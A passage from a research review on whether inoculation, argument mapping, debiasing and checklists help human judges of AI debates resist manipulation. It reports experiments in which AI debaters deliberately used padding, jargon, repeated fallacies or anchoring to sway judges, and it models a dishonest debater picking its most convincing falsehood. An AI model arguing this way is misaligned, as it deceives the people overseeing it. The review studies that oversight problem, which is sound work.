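The text lost about half its effect in eight days. The game lost about two thirds of its effect in nine days, and the remainder could have been chance. The video started with a smaller effect but kept more than three quarters of it for a month. This result, from the researchers' fifth experiment, doesn't match their discussion section, where they write that video effects were no longer statistically significant within two weeks. Testing people right after the video may have helped them remember it, since the researchers also found that quizzing people works as a booster.

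A booster is a second, later treatment, which people in these experiments received after eight or nine days. For the text, it was the same message again. The boosted group did better at 29 days than people who had read the message once, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the video, the researchers compared three boosters:

- A new video that explained again how to spot emotional language, without the warning, gave an effect of 0.44.
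- A video that repeated the warning about misinformation, without the explanation, gave 0.26.
- The original video, which contained both, gave 0.25.

Without any booster the effect was 0.23, so only the new explanation made much difference.

The researchers concluded from these findings that protection depends mainly on how well people remember the lesson. The effect fades much as ordinary memories do, quickly at first and then more slowly. Repeating the warning did not make people feel more motivated to resist.

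Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. Watching the original video again improved people's memory of it at least as much as the new explanation did, but hardly improved their judgements. Players who received a booster version of *Bad News* also remembered more after 29 days, but were not measurably better at rating misleading posts. People may remember what a technique is and still fail to notice when it is being used.

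### Arguments that the training did not show

In McGuire's 1961 experiment, refutation alone gave no protection against new objections. But in two of his earlier studies, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, it gave some protection, though less than against the objections already refuted. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own supporting arguments because they have never had to defend the belief before. If so, protection against new objections would grow for a while before it faded.

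Maertens and colleagues instead found that protection was strongest immediately after the treatment and then declined. Their text experiment used the same petition in the lesson and the attack, so it did not test McGuire's prediction about new objections. But the game and video experiments used posts that people had not seen during training. Their results suggest that people can learn a technique from one set of examples and recognise it in others, at least for a time.

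In 2017 John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported that exposing misleading argument techniques reduces their influence. FORRT's *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work. That attempt, which dealt with false experts on climate change, failed.

There is much less evidence about techniques that the training left out, which are the ones a dishonest debater would look for. Van der Linden and colleagues tested only the technique in their video. Maertens and colleagues say their video also protected people against other techniques, but the result they report is a single score for telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, which does not show how well people handled any particular technique the video left out.

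The clearest clue remains McGuire's combined defence, which gave students both reasons for a belief and answers to objections, and so protected them almost as well against new objections as against familiar ones. A debate judge has no belief to support, so the nearest equivalent to those reasons might be a general method of checking arguments, such as asking which facts would look different if the other side were right. No experiment described here tested such a method combined with answers to objections.

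### Inoculating a debate judge

A lesson for judges might begin by warning that some debaters try to sound expert instead of answering the other side. The judge would then read a short extract from a debate about why a bakery's bread failed to rise. One debater blames "suboptimal ambient fermentation parameters" and repeats the phrase three times. He never responds to his opponent's points that the yeast was a year out of date and that the same kitchen had made good loaves with fresh yeast the day before.

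This is a weakened example because it is short, the trick is obvious and the judge has no stake in the answer. The refutation would replace the jargon with plain words, "the room was too cold", and show that the claim still doesn't explain the previous day's bread. To make the exercise active, the trainer could ask the judge to write the opponent's next reply, or to defend the opposite answer with the same trick, which would show that the jargon works equally well for either side. The lesson should also include an honest debater who uses a technical term because the case requires it.

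In a debate, the opponent supplies refutations, but only after the judge has read the misleading argument. McGuire's results suggest that this order may not matter much. Students' agreement averaged 12.31 when they read the refutation after the attack and 12.16 when they read it before. A good opponent may therefore protect the judge as well as a lesson would against any argument the opponent answers. Inoculation would add more where the opponent doesn't notice the manipulation, or where the judge doesn't see why an objection to padding or jargon should count.

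How often judges would need a refresher depends on how many techniques the lesson covers. The effects of *Bad News*, which teaches six, had mostly gone after nine days, so a course on several techniques might need repeating every week. For a single technique, one new explanation after nine days kept the effect strong for another 20 days, which suggests a refresher every two or three weeks. These intervals are rough guesses, because the experiments tested people on social media posts. Judges who read debates every day might remember the lesson better through practice.

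Quizzes also seem to work as boosters, so the simplest arrangement may be a short quiz at the start of each working session, with a new extract every time. Trainers could take the extracts from recent debates in which judges chose the wrong side and experts later established the right answer. Extracts from older debates would keep judges alert to tactics that debaters may have dropped.

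## Does inoculation sharpen judgement or only make people more suspicious?

Players of *Bad News* may rate misleading posts as less reliable because they judge better or because they trust all posts less. Researchers distinguish the two with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of judgement. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to wartime studies of radar operators. Two operators may be equally good at telling an aircraft from static but differ in how readily they report one. An operator who reports every flicker never misses an aircraft but raises many false alarms, while one who waits for an unmistakable blip raises few false alarms but misses aircraft.

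### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a person reads a mix of true and false claims and decides which to believe. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true claims they believe, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false claims they believe. In the standard model, each claim leaves an impression of how true it seems. These impressions follow one bell curve for true claims and another, centred lower, for false ones. The person believes any claim whose impression exceeds a cut-off.

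Two numbers then describe the person's judgement:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves, and is zero for someone who cannot tell true claims from false ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off. It measures response bias, a general tendency to call claims true or to call them false, and is positive for someone who tends towards disbelief.

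The table shows an invented person before and after a course on misinformation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed (*H*) | 70% | 58% |
| False claims believed (*F*) | 40% | 29% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy when choosing between one true and one false side | 71% | 70% |

A study that measured only belief in false claims would show an 11-point improvement. But the share of true claims the person believes has also fallen by 12 points, and their sensitivity (the ability to tell true claims from false ones) has hardly changed.

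Only the last row matters for debate. In an idealised debate, the judge forms a separate impression of each side and must pick the side that seems truer. The chance of being right is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The criterion does not appear in this formula, because a judge who becomes more suspicious of everyone lowers both impressions equally and still picks the same side. General suspicion would make more difference in consultancy, where the judge hears one adviser and can reject the answer. The judge would then accept fewer false answers but also fewer true ones, which might be worthwhile if accepting a false answer does more harm than rejecting a true one.

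Many experiments ask people to rate claims on a seven-point scale instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can then calculate *H* and *F* for every cut-off, counting ratings of 2 or more as belief, then 3 or more, and so on. Plotting each *H* against its *F* gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates the true claim higher. Under the bell-curve model, the AUC equals the judge's accuracy in the idealised debate.

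Subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones can make greater suspicion look like better judgement. Suppose a person believes 95 per cent of true claims and 56 per cent of false ones, then raises their cut-off for believing a claim by half a standard deviation. Belief falls to 87 and 36 per cent. The gap has widened from 39 to 51 points, although *d′*, which measures how well the person tells true claims from false ones, is still about 1.5. Few true claims lay near the old cut-off, so raising it mostly affected the false ones.

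### The dispute over inoculation games

Because of this problem, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. The original studies had mostly compared average ratings. Two of them had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the published paper.

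The games seem to have made people more suspicious without making them better judges. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled the experiments, they found that players' AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the game, which was not significantly more than the 0.09 rise in the control groups, who played Tetris or nothing. Players also shifted towards answering "false" by 0.57 standard deviations, significantly more than the control groups' 0.16.

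The largest study was a partial exception. Among 13,564 players of *Bad News*, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the test headlines. The true headlines reported well-known events, and the researchers had invented the false ones. Players were already sure of the true headlines, so added suspicion could lower only their ratings of the false ones.

Players might become suspicious of true news because they have learned to notice emotional and polarising language, which reputable newspapers also use. The tests may have contributed too. Most contained more false headlines than true ones, so people may have learned that "false" was usually the right answer. That would not explain the shift among players of *Go Viral!*, whose test had equal numbers of each.

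The reanalysis did not rule out a useful gain in sensitivity. Players improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more than the control groups, but the reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.3. The true difference could have been anywhere from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of nearly 0.4.

Later experiments gave the critics more support. The independent replications in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) again found that players became more inclined to answer "false", with little if any change in sensitivity. A study of 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities had found a clear improvement, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and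 swapped the sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in sensitivity or response bias. Their study was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

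Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed eight tests of games and none of videos. Simchon and colleagues included videos and analysed over four times as many experiments, which let them detect smaller effects.

However, the 33 experiments all came from the same extended research group, which includes Sander van der Linden, one of the developers of *Bad News*. Stafford argues that if the experiments shared a flaw, adding more of them would not remove it. His example is test items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which training could help people recognise without helping them much elsewhere. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

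Some training seems to improve people's judgement of false claims without making their judgement of true ones much worse. In exploratory analyses, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that one treatment, an inoculation focused on accuracy, helped people judge false statements that supported delaying climate action and made little difference to their judgement of true statements. But the improvement was only about 0.11 standard deviations, and it did not extend to false statements that supported climate action.

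### Spotting manipulation and spotting falsehood

The results may also conflict because the experiments tested different skills. If every false headline in a test uses fearful language and no true headline does, a person who has learned to spot fearful language will answer every question correctly. The test cannot show whether the same person would reject a frightening true headline or accept a calm false one.

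*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The researchers used headlines based on real true and false news, and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative independently of whether it was true. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

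Inoculation may improve scores when misleading items contain the techniques it teaches, but do nothing when true and false items contain them equally, which could reconcile the two sides. Pennycook and colleagues say that earlier work had mostly asked people to identify techniques in invented material that made no true or false claims. Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote both their paper and the analysis of 33 experiments, so the result does not come only from critics of inoculation. Confirming the explanation would require the same people to judge both kinds of headline after the same training.

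Debates are more like these mixed headlines, since both debaters have a reason to use whatever language persuades. A judge who notices an appeal to fear learns something about how the debater argues, but perhaps nothing about who is right.

The inoculation video did improve truth judgements when Pennycook and colleagues combined it with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether claims are accurate. With both, people believed more of the true headlines. The prompt may have kept them from treating emotional language as a sign of falsehood.

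Researchers first used accuracy prompts to improve what people share online. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand analysed 20 of their own experiments with 26,863 people and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people chose to share. Pennycook gave the likely reason in an interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*. People deciding what to share often think about whether a post is important or makes them look good, and much less about whether it is true. A debate judge's task is already to decide who is right, so an accuracy prompt alone may add little. It could still help when judges have just learned a list of warning signs and might apply them too eagerly.

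### A briefing based on fact-checked claims

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested that combination more fully. They used the language model GPT-4o to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabricated information.

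These figures show which tactics are common in misinformation, but not which ones distinguish it from true claims. Fact-checkers had rated only 4 per cent of the claims true. If true claims appeal to authority just as often, noticing such an appeal does not help a reader decide whether a claim is true.

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 US adults to one of five groups. The first had no briefing, the second read an accuracy prompt, and the third read only a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". The fourth learned about the 13 groups of tactics and practised finding them in three claims, with feedback. The fifth had the full briefing, which combined the lesson on tactics with the reminder.

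Each person then rated 20 claims about recent events, such as the 2024 collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, on a seven-point scale. The 7 true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o wrote the 13 false ones. The table shows average belief in each kind of claim.

| Briefing | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
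| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Tactics only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Tactics and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The main measure, chosen before the experiment, was the gap between belief in true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but neither this difference nor the difference between the full briefing and the reminder alone was statistically significant. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was significant (*p* = 0.047) only when three people who had entered through a leaked survey link were excluded. With them included, the *p*-value was 0.20.

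The full briefing had its clearest benefit on unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. A preplanned test confirmed that the effects of the briefings depended on familiarity. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack facts about a claim rely more on how someone presents it, so knowing the usual tactics helps them more. Debate judges often lack such facts. However, people reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their answers. The estimate for unfamiliar topics was also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80.

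Inoculation showed no sign of making people more suspicious in general. Belief in true claims was almost the same in all five groups, and statistical tests ruled out a fall of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation in any group. For unfamiliar true claims, the data were too sparse to establish that belief had stayed the same, but the estimated effect of the full briefing was a slight increase.

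People who learned the tactics without the reminder did not believe fewer true claims either, so the trial, unlike the results of Pennycook and colleagues, gave no clear evidence that people need the reminder. The accuracy prompt alone also made no measurable difference, perhaps because everyone was already rating how believable the claims were.

About 15 per cent of people in the two groups that learned the tactics dropped out, compared with 8 per cent in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated. Guo and colleagues calculated that this uneven dropout could not have reversed the main result. People given the full briefing spent 33 minutes on the whole study, compared with 26 for those given no briefing, so extra time and effort may explain part of the benefit.

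A more serious concern is that the test material favoured people who had been trained. GPT-4o wrote four fifths of the original pool of false claims from instructions that listed persuasion tactics, and most of those lists used the same 13 groups of tactics that the training taught. Nobody rewrote the true claims this way. As in the earlier studies of games, trained people could score higher by recognising those tactics, without getting better at spotting falsehoods written in another style.

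### What the gain would be worth against a chosen lie

The AUC is an average, because it measures performance against a randomly chosen false claim. Suppose instead that a dishonest debater can predict how believable each of *n* false claims will seem and defends the most believable, while the honest debater has one true claim to defend. Under the bell-curve model, the judge is right with probability

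∫ φ(*x* − *d′*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ d*x*

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The integral adds up the chances that the true claim makes an impression *x* and that all *n* false claims fall below it.

A judge with an AUC of 0.76, the figure for the group with no briefing, is right 76 per cent of the time against a single random falsehood. If the debater can choose the most convincing of ten falsehoods, the judge is right only about 32 per cent of the time. Raising the AUC to 0.80 would increase that to about 38 per cent, so better sensitivity would help, but the judge would still usually be wrong. This calculation assumes that training helps equally with every falsehood, including those that use none of the taught tactics.

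### Why one language model judged worse

Guo and colleagues gave the same five briefings to two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model simulated 50 US adults and rated 240 false and 40 true claims. The table shows the ratings for only those false claims about which a model had reported having no reliable facts.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | GPT-4o-mini: false | GPT-4o-mini: AUC | Gemini: true | Gemini: false | Gemini: AUC |
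|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.60 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.59 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 0.70 |
| Reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.63 | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.74 |
| Tactics only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 0.77 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.60 |
| Tactics and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 0.78 | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

Both models did best with the full briefing and improved far more than people did. For GPT-4o-mini, almost all the improvement in AUC came from the list of tactics. Adding the reminder widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims but barely changed how well it ranked them.

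Gemini became worse at telling true claims from false ones when it had the list without the reminder. It rated true claims lower than before but false claims no lower, and its AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.60. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings and left the ranking roughly unchanged.

Guo and colleagues think the reminder helps by stopping a judge from treating persuasive wording alone as a sign of falsehood. Gemini had many chances to make that mistake with the true claims. Several cited the FBI, for example, and appeals to authority were the most common tactic on the list. That may be why the true claims lost credibility, but it does not explain why the false ones didn't.

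The models' version of the reminder was also more detailed than the one people read. It explained that many true claims cite experts or stir emotions, and told the model to consider separately whether each claim was accurate. That instruction is an accuracy prompt, so the full briefing resembles the combination that worked in the study by Pennycook and colleagues. With both parts, Gemini's AUC went from its worst to its best.

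### The honest debater who writes persuasively

A debate judge could make the same mistake as Gemini. Suppose a judge with a *d′* of 0.78 learns to distrust persuasive writing and takes half a standard deviation off the score of any side that uses it. If both sides write persuasively, or neither does, the penalty doesn't change which side wins, and the judge is still right 71 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to 82 per cent if only the dishonest side writes persuasively, and falls to 58 per cent if only the honest side does.

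If the honest and dishonest sides were each the persuasive one in half of these one-sided debates, accuracy would be about 70 per cent, slightly worse than with no training. Marking down the persuasive side helps only if that side is dishonest in more than about 55 per cent of them. That might be true of social media posts, where people spreading falsehoods may rely more on fear and outrage. There is less reason to expect it in debate, where the same reward trains both sides.

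If both debaters adapted to the penalty by writing plainly, it would rarely apply, but honest debaters would lose a legitimate way to draw attention to important evidence. In the reservoir example, a judge who had learned to treat fear as a warning sign might discount the frightening description of seepage through the dam, even though the seepage was the most relevant fact in the debate.

A trained judge could restate the argument without the tactic and decide whether what remains supports the answer, instead of subtracting marks for the tactic. The point about seepage would remain, while a page of jargon about drought would lose most of its force. None of these experiments tested this on debates. A trial should report accuracy separately for debates in which only the honest side uses a taught tactic.

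## Does teaching people to evaluate arguments make them harder to mislead?

A judge who has restated an argument in plain words still has to decide whether it supports the answer, and lessons in argument evaluation aim to improve that decision. Irving and Askell wanted a skill that judges could use on subjects they had never practised, and these lessons are an obvious candidate for teaching one.

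### Noticing a tactic in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues' experiment with four detective stories shows what judges notice without training. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In the manipulated debates, one side used padding, jargon, a repeated fallacy or anchoring. Debaters who used anchoring built their whole case around facts from the opening speech, which encouraged judges to give too much weight to what came first. Overall, judgements shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

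After the verdict, participants said which side had seemed more biased. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 30 per cent correctly named the manipulative side. They had ruled for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. Learning to spot a tactic may help judges resist it, but these judges may instead have remembered a side as biased because they had just ruled against it. People were also poor at telling whether a debate contained any manipulation. Among readers of manipulated debates, 55 per cent reported bias, compared with 49 per cent among readers of unmanipulated ones.

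Judges who identified the side using manipulative tactics were no better at finding the culprit (52 per cent were right, compared with 51 per cent of the others). The true side used the tactics as often as the false side, so ignoring them prevents some wrong verdicts but also some right ones. Recognising the tactics may still help, but the benefit would appear in debates where only the dishonest side used them.

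People who said they were already familiar with the tactic used in their debate were swayed by it as often as people who were not. Experience judging or taking part in debates did not consistently protect people either.

Of the 242 judges' explanations that the researchers analysed, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence. Of those judges, 77 per cent were right, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. But 53 of the 56 explanations came from the two stories that people found easiest. In one, about a diamond necklace, heel marks in a carpet pointed to the culprit, and 85 per cent of judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25 per cent of the others. In the other, about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse, at 63 per cent compared with 76. A lesson on physical evidence might therefore help only when the decisive clue is physical.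 The judges who relied on physical evidence also sided with the manipulated side 69 per cent of the time, so this approach did not protect them from the tactics.

Differences between stories may also explain an apparent advantage of speaking first. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so the comparison is between two stories and two others.

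A randomised trial of training would avoid these problems, because trained and untrained judges would read the same mix of stories and their verdicts could not affect what they had learned.

Even successful training could prevent only some of a judge's mistakes, because a judge can evaluate only the arguments that the debaters make. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12 per cent of debates. The researchers read the transcripts of those debates and found that in a quarter of them the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Most of the wrong verdicts came from weak arguments by the honest side, which often chose poor quotations.

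### What general courses achieve

Researchers have tested many courses in critical thinking, mostly on students. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, combined 341 results from studies that used standardised tests and had a comparison group. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, so a typical student who took such a course would outscore about 62 per cent of those who did not.

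Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger gains. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers, gives figures from the meta-analysis's first analysis of a larger set of results. The average gain was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after a course, and 0.30 in true experiments. A before-and-after study counts anything the students would have learned anyway as an effect of the course.

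Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concludes that most of the tests also fall short of the usual standards of measurement. Even a reliable test may measure little more than intelligence or critical reading. Better reading would still help a debate judge, since misreading contributed to a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2024 experiment.

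### Drawing the argument as a map

The largest improvements have come mainly from courses built around computer-based argument mapping, according to *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*. An argument map is a diagram of how claims support or oppose a conclusion. Under the rules in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), the person drawing the map groups claims that support a conclusion only when taken together and puts independent reasons in separate groups. They also attach each objection to whatever it opposes and add any unstated premise the argument needs.

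The case for drought in the reservoir debate would look like this:

- Drought lowered the reservoir.
  - *Because* rainfall was a fifth below normal, *and* (unstated) a shortfall of that size would explain the loss.
  - *However*, the level fell as fast in wet weeks as in dry ones, *and* rain would have slowed a loss caused by drought.
    - *However*, the wet weeks are only one observation, *and* (unstated) the rest of the record outweighs them.

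The map reduces a full page to a few short claims. It lists the rainfall figure once, although the debater returned to it four times, and it contains no jargon because the judge wrote it in plain words. The judge can also see that the debater's answer to the wet weeks depends on an unstated premise. The debater's only other record is the rainfall figure, which does not explain why the level kept falling when it rained.

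A judge would not learn from mapping an argument whether a premise is true or whether both debaters have overlooked a more important fact. A dishonest debater could still win with a well-organized argument based on unrepresentative records if the opponent failed to object.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester argument-mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations on critical-thinking tests. The 15 most intensive courses averaged 0.85. Students gain about 0.11 from a semester at university anyway, so van Gelder credited the courses with roughly 0.6. At the time, nobody had compared them with other courses in a large randomised trial.

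Cullen and colleagues added a control group. Over several years, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, before and after the seminar. They got 2.6 more questions right the second time, while 56 students who had not taken the seminar got about 0.5 more right, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

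Students were not assigned at random, but the researchers recruited controls mainly from people who had wanted a place in the seminar, so the two groups were probably similarly motivated. The controls did not get equivalent teaching without the maps, so the gain may owe as much to weekly individual feedback as to the maps. The seminar also took roughly 100 hours per student, with three hours of class and about five and a half hours of problem sets a week.

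The size of the measured gain also depends on the test. Many studies of argument mapping used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. In research that gave students both this test and the LSAT questions, gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the California test is less dependable, which would make van Gelder's pooled figure harder to interpret.

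### Learning fallacies by name

Lessons on fallacies teach people to recognise specific faults in reasoning. Liu and colleagues used seven fallacies in their debates, including the straw man, which misstates an opponent's case to make it easier to attack, and the hasty generalisation, which draws a broad conclusion from too few cases.

People have room to improve. Only 24 per cent of the 76 participants who read a debate with a repeated fallacy could name the side that used it, and 8 per cent picked the right description of the tactic. Some of the others may have noticed a fault but not recognised it in the questionnaire, which described all seven fallacies as a "reasoning shortcut".

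Fallacy lessons would cover only one of the four tactics in the experiment. A debater can write a long, technical case organised around its opening facts without committing any textbook fallacy. In the reservoir debate, quoting the rainfall figure accurately and repeating it four times is not a fallacy.

Judges also need to learn what to do after finding a fallacy. Suppose the honest debater argues that the reservoir began to fall soon after repairs to the dam, so the repairs must have caused a leak. This is a fallacy because one event can follow another without being caused by it, but the leak is real. The judge should disregard the argument and decide on the remaining evidence, rather than rule against the honest side for making a bad argument.

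### Games and videos about bias

Debiasing training addresses errors in the reader's own thinking, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials in educational settings with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies they could combine, training reduced biased answers by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of distorted results, and some unfavourable trials may have gone unpublished.

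Some of the largest reported effects come from a detective game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, developed with funding from a US intelligence research agency. Players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out three biases. After each level, the game shows them how biased their decisions were, explains how to avoid the biases and gives them practice problems. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared the game with a 30-minute video about the same biases. The first two rows of the table show how far biased answers fell from the starting level, in standard deviations. The other rows show scores out of 100 on a test of recognising the biases.

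| | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in biased answers, at once | 1.68 | 0.69 |
| Fall in biased answers, after 8 weeks | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| Recognising biases, before training | 36 | 35 |
| Recognising biases, at once | 59 | 69 |
| Recognising biases, after 8 weeks | 48 | 51 |

The video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did, but the game reduced those biases more. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that familiarity with a tactic did not help people resist it. A course for debate judges should therefore measure their verdicts as well as their ability to label the tactics in an argument.

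The experiment had no untrained group, so the falls in the table probably overstate the effect of training. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played a debiasing game. Taking the test more than once seems to improve scores by itself.

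Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that measured debiasing at least two weeks after training. Most found lasting benefits from games, in some cases for up to 12 weeks. However, the questionnaires that measured anchoring were too unreliable to support any conclusion. Morewedge and colleagues used one of these questionnaires in a second experiment, where both a game and a video appeared to reduce anchoring.

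### Training that students had to apply without a reminder

People who take a bias test straight after a lesson on bias know what the researchers are looking for. To avoid this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, offered the game *Missing* to business students in Paris and tested them with an apparently unrelated exercise in one of their ordinary classes. Some students had played the game before the exercise, while others were due to play it afterwards or had missed their session.

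The exercise was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a launch in cold weather. Each student managed a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race despite a history of engine failures. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. The first graph alone looked inconclusive. The graphs had different scales, but students who compared them could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold on race day.

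Of the untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had played the game. The abstract gives the reduction as 29 per cent, but the reduction calculated from these figures is 19 per cent. The timetable, not random assignment, determined who trained first, and the trained students also scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference in racing choices remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and several other characteristics.

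The 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier chose to race 63 per cent of the time. They did not do significantly worse than the students who had played more recently. But with a group this small, their difference from the untrained students could also be due to chance, so the evidence that the benefit lasts is weak.

The racing exercise is a useful comparison for debate because it misled students without a false statement or a textbook fallacy. Students had to combine the material themselves to see the warning, and most trained students still made the wrong decision. In a debate, an opponent could put the two graphs side by side, which might help the judge more than the game helped the students.

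### What legal judges still get wrong

Courtroom judges spend their careers weighing opposing arguments, so a short course for debate judges might not fix mistakes that courtroom judges still make. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked whether these "experienced, well-trained, and highly motivated decision makers" are prone to the same five common illusions as everyone else. They went on to study anchoring in particular.

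When judges choose a number, such as a sum in damages, an earlier number can pull their choice towards it. The ABA Journal's *'Cognitive Traps' Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey* (2008) reported on an informal survey at a legal conference that year about a teacher who had lost an arm in an accident. Half the participants learned that the teacher had offered to settle for $100,000, and the other half that the offer was $10 million. Most of the first group thought a judge would value the pain and suffering at between $500,000 and $2 million, while most of the second group said between $1 million and $5 million.

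A judge might learn something about an injury from a settlement offer, but nothing from some other anchors. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Guthrie, Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2015) found that misleading numbers affected damages and criminal sentences in studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) showed that even a street address could influence the judgements of 563 judges.

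An opponent may not be able to undo an anchor by offering a different number. The same researchers explained on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that people tend to focus on one of the available anchors. Some evidence suggests that reasonable anchors influence people more than misleading ones, which would help an honest debater, but a dishonest debater can also choose a figure that sounds reasonable.

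Legal judges may keep this bias because they seldom learn what the right number would have been, whereas training with feedback supplies the answer. Debate judges also choose between two answers rather than name a sum. In the detective debates, anchoring moved verdicts an estimated 9.2 points towards the side that used it, but the confidence interval ran from 2.4 points away from that side to 20.4 points towards it.

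### Checklists

With a checklist, judges don't have to remember what they were taught, because the questions are in front of them each time. Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges could assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They took the idea partly from *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), and report that checklists and similar procedures have made rulings more consistent from one judge to another.

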